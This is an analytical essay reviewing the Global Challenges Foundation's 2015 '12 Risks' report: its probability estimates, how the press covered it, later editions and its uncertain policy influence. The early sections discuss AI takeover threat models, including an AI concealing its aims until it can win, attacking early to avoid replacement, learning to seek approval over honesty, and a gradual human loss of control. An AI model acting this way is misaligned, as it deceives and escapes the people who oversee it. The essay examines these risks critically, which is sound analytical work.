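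He claims that unless an AI's goals specify the survival and value of humanity in full detail, it will create a world without people, or without what makes human life meaningful. This is probably the weakest step in the argument. It suggests that programmers must write out human values in full, but a machine can learn much of what people want from examples and feedback. The report itself summarises a survey of safety proposals that lists such learning among the most promising long-term approaches. Learning has its own dangers, since an AI may learn to seek approval when its trainers wanted it to be honest, or apply a lesson correctly in familiar cases but wrongly in new ones. So an incomplete list of values may not be fatal, even if the worry behind the claim is justified.

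Armstrong argues that an AI would attack people only if it expected to win, and would remain a normal part of society until then. He adds that an AI able to bring down civilisation could also kill the survivors. He therefore concludes that extinction is more likely than any lesser harm. The danger is described as almost "all or nothing" in the probability chapter.

This assumes that the AI judges its chances well and can choose its moment. Armstrong notes elsewhere that people might contain an attack if the AI has limited intelligence or has to act before it is ready. It might have to act early if its owners planned to replace it or a rival AI was about to overtake it. A failed attack could kill a great many people, but civilisation could still recover.

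The probability of the whole chain is very sensitive to the probability of each step. To take an example that is not from the report, suppose disaster requires five things: human-level AI arrives this century, it becomes far more capable than people, control fails, its goals are incompatible with human survival, and it wins. If each has a 63% chance given the ones before it, the total is about 10%. At 40% each it is about 1%, and at 25% about 0.1%. Reasonable people could defend any of these numbers, which makes a range as wide as 0–10% easier to understand. The calculation also leaves out any other routes to disaster there may be.

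### Many AIs and a slow loss of influence

Armstrong also thinks that if extra intelligence brings low returns, there would probably be many AIs with different abilities and jobs. They could cause mass unemployment, fight wars, and make other dangerous technologies available. Some might begin as "whole brain emulations", which are detailed computer copies of human brains. He thinks these would have safer goals but be more likely to suffer.

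This scenario conflicts with the table. If AI can cause terrible wars without ending humanity, the probability of crossing the threshold should be higher than the probability of an infinite impact. The table makes the two equal, which implies that people would not recover from any AI catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* describes two ways AI could cause a recoverable catastrophe, besides people losing control of AGI: people may use AI to wage more destructive wars, and AI may speed up fields such as biology faster than governments can manage the risks.

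Armstrong's list of possible consequences also includes "human redundancy", which suggests a slower danger that requires no attack. Governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some power over them. If AIs could fill most of these roles, leaders would have less reason to care what the public wants. A company that kept humans in charge of every decision might lose business to one that didn't, and an equally cautious army might fear losing a war. Each transfer of authority could be sensible for whoever made it, even if together they left people unable to control the world.

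People would have more chances to notice and stop this than to stop a sudden attack. They would begin with the votes, property and legal authority, which they could use to keep certain decisions in human hands. But competition between countries could make such rules hard to maintain, and a population that depended on AI for food and medicine might face great hardship if it changed course.

The report's categories don't fit a gradual loss of human control to AI well. If people lost control but lived comfortably, civilisation would not have collapsed and nobody would have died, so there would be no infinite impact. If their living conditions slowly worsened until they died out, the impact would be infinite, but perhaps only after the 100 years the estimate covers. A gradual process could also stop at many points, so the danger from AI is not simply all or nothing.

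Armstrong also thinks a safe and extremely intelligent AI could easily combat most of the other risks on the list. If so, delaying AI to make it safer might prolong the danger from pandemics or nuclear war. But on the report's own numbers, accepting the AI risk to reduce the others is not worthwhile if the true AI risk is anywhere near 10%. Removing all the other risks would lower the probability of an infinite impact by only about 0.14 percentage points.

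### Later estimates of the risk from AI

The 0–10% range has turned out to be close to what many AI researchers believe. *Extinction of the human species* cites a survey of 2,778 AI authors. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was therefore below 10% with some wordings and at least 10% with others. Estimates at or above Pamlin and Armstrong's upper limit are common in the field. In 2023, many leading technologists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though many other research leaders consider such an outcome highly unlikely.

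This agreement is weaker support than it seems. Researchers who know how to build AI don't necessarily know how to predict its effects on civilisation, and no one has a record of correct forecasts about human extinction. All the AI sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on subjective opinion. Averaging opinions can cancel out individual errors, but only if people judge independently, and members of a close-knit field tend to share assumptions.

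Surveys can also give inconsistent results. For example, three experts might put the chance of superintelligent AI at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 90%, 50% and 10%, respectively. The median answer to each question is 50%, which suggests a total risk of 25%. But the experts' own totals are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

Beard and colleagues recommend more structured methods of estimating probabilities, both for AI and for any update of the report. In the Delphi technique, experts answer a set of questions and give their reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts then revise their answers over one or more rounds. A newer method, the IDEA protocol, lets experts debate their differences directly before each submits a final anonymous estimate. These methods can't make up for missing evidence or a biased choice of experts.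 But they would at least record why someone chose 1% or 10%, so that others could change the estimate if a reason turned out to be wrong.

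## What the report proposed and what can be shown of its influence

In *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, Pamlin and Armstrong write that only the report's contribution to "concrete results" will ultimately show whether it succeeded. They also write that it will have achieved its goals when key decision-makers recognise how large the risks are and how far people can reduce them. The first standard is harder to meet, because a government could express that recognition in a speech, while concrete results require action that the report helped bring about.

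### The ten proposals

In the last chapter, Pamlin makes ten proposals in about six pages. Several concern how experts present risks. He wants tables, graphs and key conclusions to include the whole probability distribution, and he doesn't accept missing data as an excuse for leaving out the tail. He also asks governments and companies not to confuse an uncertain risk with a low one, and to prepare more drastic plans in case new findings make an infinite impact more likely.

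Pamlin is just as concerned about describing probabilities in words. A one-in-ten chance that someone will attend a lecture sounds low, but nobody would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for any probability from 0 to 10%, and a politician who reads the phrase without its definition may conclude that the risk needs no attention. Pamlin suggests using only numbers in summaries for policymakers. For comparison, he reprints the scale from Sweden's national risk assessment, where the worst category of impact starts at just over 50 deaths. His table mistakenly equates once in 5,000 years with 0.002% a year instead of 0.02%.

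These are the most practical of the ten proposals because they are cheap and need no treaty. But showing the whole distribution helps only if someone can estimate the tail, and the report had only placeholder estimates for most of the twelve risks.

Pamlin also wants early warning systems that draw on phones, sensors and large data sets and cover several risks at once. They would track decisions as well as physical changes, so a new law or a large investment could trigger a warning if it made a catastrophe more likely. He acknowledges that this would first require a lot of research into thresholds. The idea suits slow, measurable processes such as warming or species loss. It is much less clear what a system could detect before someone released an engineered pathogen or developers lost control of an AI.

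Four smaller proposals support these. Pamlin wants a common process for risk assessments, because experts use such different methods and data that their results are hard to compare. He wants better tools for visualising complex systems and more recognition for people and organisations that act early. He also proposes leadership networks that bring together experts in finance, security policy and law with people who have practical solutions.

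The last two proposals would create something new at the global level. One is a "Global Risk and Opportunity Indicator" within the United Nations, with sub-indicators for different areas. It would track how the risks affect one another, who is increasing or reducing them, and who would suffer or benefit. Publishing who is responsible could embarrass governments into acting, but it also gives them a reason to block the indicator. Combining the risks into one number would also be difficult. If the indicator added up the report's probabilities of infinite impact, the AI estimate could dominate the total.

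The other is a Global Risk Organisation, though Pamlin asks only that people explore the possibility. It would coordinate probability estimates, early warning, solutions and legal development. The first step could be a centre that gathers knowledge and drafts proposals but has no power to carry them out. Pamlin doesn't specify the organisation's members, budget or voting rules, which countries with nuclear weapons would want to know before joining.

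### The press in February 2015

The *Financial Times* published Clive Cookson's *Twelve ways the world could end* on 13 February 2015. The blog post *Twelve Ways the World Could End* (2015) expresses mild suspicion about the date because it was a Friday the 13th.

Cookson printed the probabilities of infinite impact but not those of crossing the threshold. For nuclear war, he gave the 0.005% probability of infinite impact but omitted the 5% chance of a war that crosses the threshold. He wrote that the team did not even guess at a probability for ecological collapse, although it had estimated a 0.5% chance of crossing the threshold. He also called the figures very conservative and did not mention that Pamlin and Armstrong regarded them as placeholders.

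Armstrong told Cookson that putting the risk of extinction below 5% would be "wildly overconfident". Without AI, the report's figures for infinite impact add up to only about 0.14%, so his remark is consistent with them only if AI adds nearly 5% or more. Either Armstrong was much more worried about AI than the report's range of 0–10% suggests, or he did not trust the other figures much.

The Independent's *The 12 terrifying ways researchers think human civilisation is most likely to* (2015) presented the list as the twelve most likely ways for civilisation to end. Pamlin and Armstrong had chosen the risks by how severe they could be, and they gave a supervolcano about a one in three million chance of causing an infinite impact this century. Grist's *12 ways you and everyone you know could die* turned the list into a comic countdown with climate change as the "top-rated risk", although the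 order follows the report's four groups and isn't a ranking.

Two other articles were closer to what Pamlin and Armstrong wanted. Elektor's *Technology's Part In Existential Risk To Humanity* (2015) explained that "infinite" meant irreversible, and quoted their view that technology could solve global problems as well as create them. Common Dreams' *This is How the World Ends* said the report aimed to encourage global collaboration. It was the only one of these five articles to list any of the ten proposals, and it listed six, including the indicator and the Global Risk Organisation. The report got attention, but most of the coverage was about the dangers and left out what people might do about them.

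### How the Foundation's list changed

The Foundation named its later series after "global catastrophic risk", the looser term that Pamlin and Armstrong had criticised, and calls the 2016 edition the first in the series. Gizmodo reported that this edition set the threshold at events that kill about a tenth of the world's population or do comparable harm. A tenth was roughly 740 million people, well below the 2015 threshold of two billion.

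*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar et al., 2016) claimed in a full-page quotation that, if an estimate from the Stern Review on climate economics was correct, the average person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. *The Atlantic* and *Fortune* both ran stories on the comparison. The *Fortune* story, *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die* (Geier, 2016), attributed it to a British "Global Challenges Forum".

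About one American in 9,395 dies in a car crash each year, or roughly 0.01%, while the Stern Review used a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, explains in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) that Stern had assumed the 0.1% figure, not estimated it, for a model of how to weigh the interests of future generations. After a critic pointed this out on Tumblr, the Global Priorities Project, where most of the report's authors worked, published an erratum and got *The Atlantic* to correct its story. The magazine's correction misstated the assumption as a ".01 chance", which is ten times too high.

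At 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction within a century is about 9.5%. This is about 70 times the total of the 2015 figures for infinite impact excluding AI, so the Foundation published two very different estimates of the danger in little more than a year. Stern's assumption also undercuts Pamlin and Armstrong's complaint that he had left out the possibility of an infinite impact, because it was an allowance for extinction.

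Sandman thinks the basic argument holds despite the error, because people take precautions against car crashes even though the odds are low, and they could do the same for extinction. That is fair, but how much precaution makes sense still depends on the probability of extinction, which the comparison had seemed to provide.

Later editions changed the list considerably, as shown by the contents of the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2018* (2018), *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2023) and *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026).

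| Subject | 2015 | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a second chapter on tipping points | Yes |
| Ecological collapse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear war only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asteroids | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Military decision-making |
| Pandemics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
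| Supervolcanoes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unknown risks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Synthetic biology | Yes | Within other risks | Within other risks | No |
| Nanotechnology | Yes | No chapter | No | No |
| Global system collapse | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bad global governance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Solar geoengineering | No | Yes | No | No |
| Population size | No | No | Yes | No |

The 2018 edition no longer lists bad governance as a separate risk and instead has a chapter on how the world governs each danger. This is an improvement, because poor governance makes most of the other risks worse and fit awkwardly on a list that also included asteroids. It is harder to understand why the 2026 edition has no chapter on pandemics, since the Foundation's director warned in the 2022 edition that COVID-19 would not be the last one.

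The treatment of AI changed more gradually. In 2018 it was one of several "emerging" risks, and the contributors included five people from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI. By 2022 it was the only one left. Both editions acknowledge that such risks might not seem an immediate concern, but add that climate change and nuclear weapons were unknown a century ago. Denise Garcia, a political scientist who sits on a global commission on responsible military AI, wrote the 2026 chapter, which is about AI in military decision-making. The foreword to that edition calls for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

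The narrower subject of military AI has advantages, because diplomats can negotiate rules for weapons more easily than rules for an intelligence explosion, and the use of AI in military decisions also affects the risk of nuclear war. But in 2015 Armstrong feared that people would lose control of an extremely capable AI, whoever had built it. The 2026 edition has no separate chapter on that danger, even though AI has become far more capable since 2015.

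### Evidence of influence on policy

The best evidence of influence would be an official document that cited the 2015 report as a reason for a decision. Academics cite the report, and Beard and colleagues criticise its probabilities at length, but neither fact shows that a government used it. PreventionWeb, the United Nations' portal for disaster risk, lists the Foundation's 2017 edition in its entry *Global catastrophic risks 2017* (2017). This makes that edition easier for officials to find, but doesn't show that any of them acted on it or on the 2015 report. Whether a parliament, ministry or UN body has relied on the 2015 report in a paper of its own remains an open question.

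The Foundation's spending is easier to trace. In May 2018 it brought more than 200 people to Stockholm and awarded its New Shape Prize, worth $1.8 million in total, to three proposals for better global governance. It then funded working groups to develop the most promising ideas and arranged for them to present at the Paris Peace Forum that November. This resembles Pamlin's leadership networks and could count as a concrete result of the report, but Szombatfalvy was already arguing for better global decision-making before 2015, so the Foundation might well have done the same without it. The prize also doesn't show that any government adopted the winning ideas.

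There were also contacts with officials. NASA's planetary defence officer and a member of the UN's space office contributed to the 2022 edition, but they were informing the Foundation. Baum's institute received $50,000 from the US Department of Homeland Security in 2015–2016 for work on catastrophic risks from emerging technologies. The grant shows that someone in the department was interested in the subject and knew one of the people behind the report, but not that the report played any part in the award.

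That department later became responsible for the American policy that most resembles the report. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act required the department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. They had to estimate likelihood and consequences separately and include very unlikely threats. The research organisation RAND (2024) carried out an assessment for them that covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change and AI, all of which have counterparts on the 2015 list.

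The overlap between the Act's six risks and the report's list is weak evidence of influence. Pamlin and Armstrong built their list largely from dangers that earlier surveys had mentioned, so any later list from the same literature would probably overlap with it. Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* had covered all six in 2008. It would be more convincing if the Act shared something distinctive with the report, such as the term "infinite impact", the threshold of two billion people, or an entry for bad global governance. The Act instead uses "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", the terms that Pamlin and Armstrong wanted to improve on.

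In its acknowledgements, RAND credits other sources, thanking FEMA staff for advice on the federal government's most pressing questions about civilisation collapse and human extinction, and three colleagues for connections to other scholars of global catastrophic risk. Ideas from the 2015 report could have reached RAND through those scholars, but so could ideas from anyone else in the field. The case that the report influenced the Act therefore depends on resemblance alone and remains unproven.

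Other causes are at least as plausible. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* had described the category in 2002, including the dangers of nuclear war, nanotechnology and machine intelligence, and several institutes were promoting the subject by 2015. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) proposed a UN office for reducing existential risk, an idea close to Pamlin's Global Risk Organisation. If the UN ever created such an office, it would be hard to tell which proposal had led to it. Legislators had also just experienced a global disaster in COVID-19. The boom in AI chatbots is a weaker explanation for the Act, because senators introduced the bill in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The boom may have had more effect on how seriously people took the AI part of RAND's assessment.

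### The proposals in 2026

The report has not demonstrably succeeded by the stricter of Pamlin and Armstrong's two tests. Most of its proposals have some counterpart today, usually a partial one.

| Proposal | Closest counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leadership networks | Groups for single risks, such as the commission on military AI |
| Coordinated risk assessment | Separate national and international assessments without a common method |
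| Early warning systems | Systems for particular hazards, such as asteroids and extreme weather |
| Visualisation of complex systems | Climate simulators and diagrams of planetary boundaries |
| Highlighting early movers | Scattered prizes and awards |
| Whole probability distribution | Parts of the IPCC's reports and the US Act |
| Focus on extreme events | The US Act and RAND's assessment |
| Clearer language about risk | Little change, since the IPCC still uses "very unlikely" for 0–10% |
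| Global Risk and Opportunity Indicator | Nothing that covers all the risks |
| Global Risk Organisation | No apparent counterpart |

Some of these counterparts are older than the report. The International Asteroid Warning Network already existed in 2015, and Rockström and colleagues introduced the planetary boundaries in 2009. The boundaries are limits for nine processes, such as climate and freshwater use, that keep the Earth stable. They come closest to Pamlin's indicator because people can track how many have been crossed over time. The Global Challenges Foundation reported in its 2022 edition that humanity had crossed five of the nine, and in 2026 it gives the number as seven. But the boundaries cover only the environment and don't measure the chance of a collapse.

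The IPCC has moved towards Pamlin's position on extreme outcomes. The summary for policymakers in its 2021 report on climate science discussed unlikely but very damaging outcomes, such as the collapse of ice sheets. Climate scientists had their own reasons for this, including better models and years of argument within the field. The United Nations published a Global Risk Report in 2025, but it drew on a survey of opinion, an approach Pamlin and Armstrong had criticised in the World Economic Forum's reports.
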